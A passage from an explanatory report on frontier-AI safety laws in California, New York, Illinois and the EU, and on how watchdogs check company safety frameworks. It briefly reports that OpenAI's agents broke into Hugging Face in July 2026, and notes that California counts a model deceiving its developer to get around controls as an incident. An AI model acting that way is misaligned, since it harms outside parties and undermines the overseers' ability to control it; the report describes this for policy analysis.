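The law's good-faith exception probably would not settle the case either, because it covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework. If the Midas Project is right about what the clause means, OpenAI could have broken the law through an honest misreading, although the fine depends on how serious the violation was. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. That would require more than one violation, and the law does not specify how to count them.

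Outsiders also lack the evidence to settle the matter. The safeguards apply when a company uses a model internally on a large scale, so the Midas Project had to judge mostly from what OpenAI had published. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the office must keep them confidential.

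Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It is unclear whether the state has taken any action since then.

The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for internal use. With a ruling on the February allegation, both sides could have argued from a settled meaning of the clause.

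### New York and Illinois

New York's final law closely follows California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the law uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same language on what a framework must cover. Large developers must update their frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable public authority within 24 hours.

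New York also creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office and renew it every two years. If the company is privately held, the statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. It can also write rules requiring developers to report or publish more, so the list of mandatory disclosures could grow without a new law.

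New York's legislators weakened their law too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The final version also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Outsiders cannot verify most of what a company writes about itself, which limits every rater in this field. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 address this weakness. An auditor with access to internal records could establish whether a company had put a safeguard in place, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-5.3-Codex. How much this helps watchdogs will depend on how much of each audit becomes public.

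### Europe's duties run mostly to the regulator

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice explaining how to comply, and a company can sign it or show in some other way that it meets its duties. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies in their 2025 index, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the full Code. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Midjourney had not signed.

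European law requires less public disclosure than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers publish their reports, while similar disclosures under the AI Act go directly to regulators. The Code only encourages its signatories to consider publishing what they document.

The same is true of policy edits. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company that changes its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. An unexplained edit can therefore break a commitment in Europe as well, but a change tracker will show it only if the company publishes the document.

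The main exception is training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office, whether or not it signed the Code. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Did the Transparency Index influence these laws?

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the first edition of the index into the AI Act's transparency requirements and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. The claim is plausible, because the index appeared in October 2023, before the EU had agreed the final text. But it is hard to check, because the researchers do not name a provision that came from the index, and many other people were asking for similar disclosures.

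The index and the European rules have since become more closely linked. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leads, was also one of the Code's 13 authors. The researchers matched some of their 2025 indicators to the AI Office's template for training data, and they expect the legal duty to raise scores in later editions. If scores rise, it will be partly because companies are answering the same questions for both.

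Companies that had signed the Code, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average in the 2025 index than those that had not, but this does not show that the Code made them more transparent. Companies wrote their reports in May and June 2025, before the duties took effect in August, and the EU could not impose fines until August 2026. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not affected how much companies disclosed.

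The signatories were also more likely to have written their own reports for the index (five of eight, compared with two of the five others), which tends to raise a company's score. Companies that are already open may be more willing to sign. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points. The medians, which one extreme score affects less, still differ by nine points, at 40 and 31.

There is better evidence that the Code has changed what companies write about. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Wan and colleagues point out that Google's latest safety framework now mentions it.

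### What the law leaves to voluntary watchdogs

The legal requirements leave out much of what companies disclose least. The table compares the five most opaque topics in the 2025 index with what developers must now publish.

| Topic | Points earned, 2025 index | Public duty in California | Public duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Documentation under a separate law | Summary of training content |
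| Data on how people use the model | 25% | None | None |
| Computing power and energy | 26% | None | None |
| Impact on users and the economy | 29% | None | None |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Documentation under a separate law | Summary of training content |

Since January 2026, California law has separately required developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data used to train systems released since the start of 2022. A watchdog can now check whether these documents and the European summaries exist and contain useful information.

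On the other three topics, the public still depends on companies to volunteer information and on projects that ask for it. SB 53 requires a developer to state a model's intended uses, but not how many people use it or what they use it for. New York's model reports follow California's list. In Europe, the AI Office can learn about computing power and energy use from a company's technical documentation, but the public has no right to see that documentation.

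Some safety information also stays with governments. California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe what they removed and why. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2027. California also defines incidents narrowly. If a model's misconduct causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage, it counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

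Anyone, including a watchdog, can report an incident to the office. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The law also protects employees who handle safety risks if they report a danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to employees who go to a watchdog or a journalist.

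Above all, the law does not assess a framework's contents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Legislators acknowledged part of this limit in the bill, writing that they intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same statement.

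A duty to follow the framework can discourage precise promises, because breaking a numerical limit is easier to prove in court than failing to provide "appropriate" safeguards. SaferAI's ratings encourage precision by giving lower marks for vague or optional wording, but neither California nor New York has an official equivalent.
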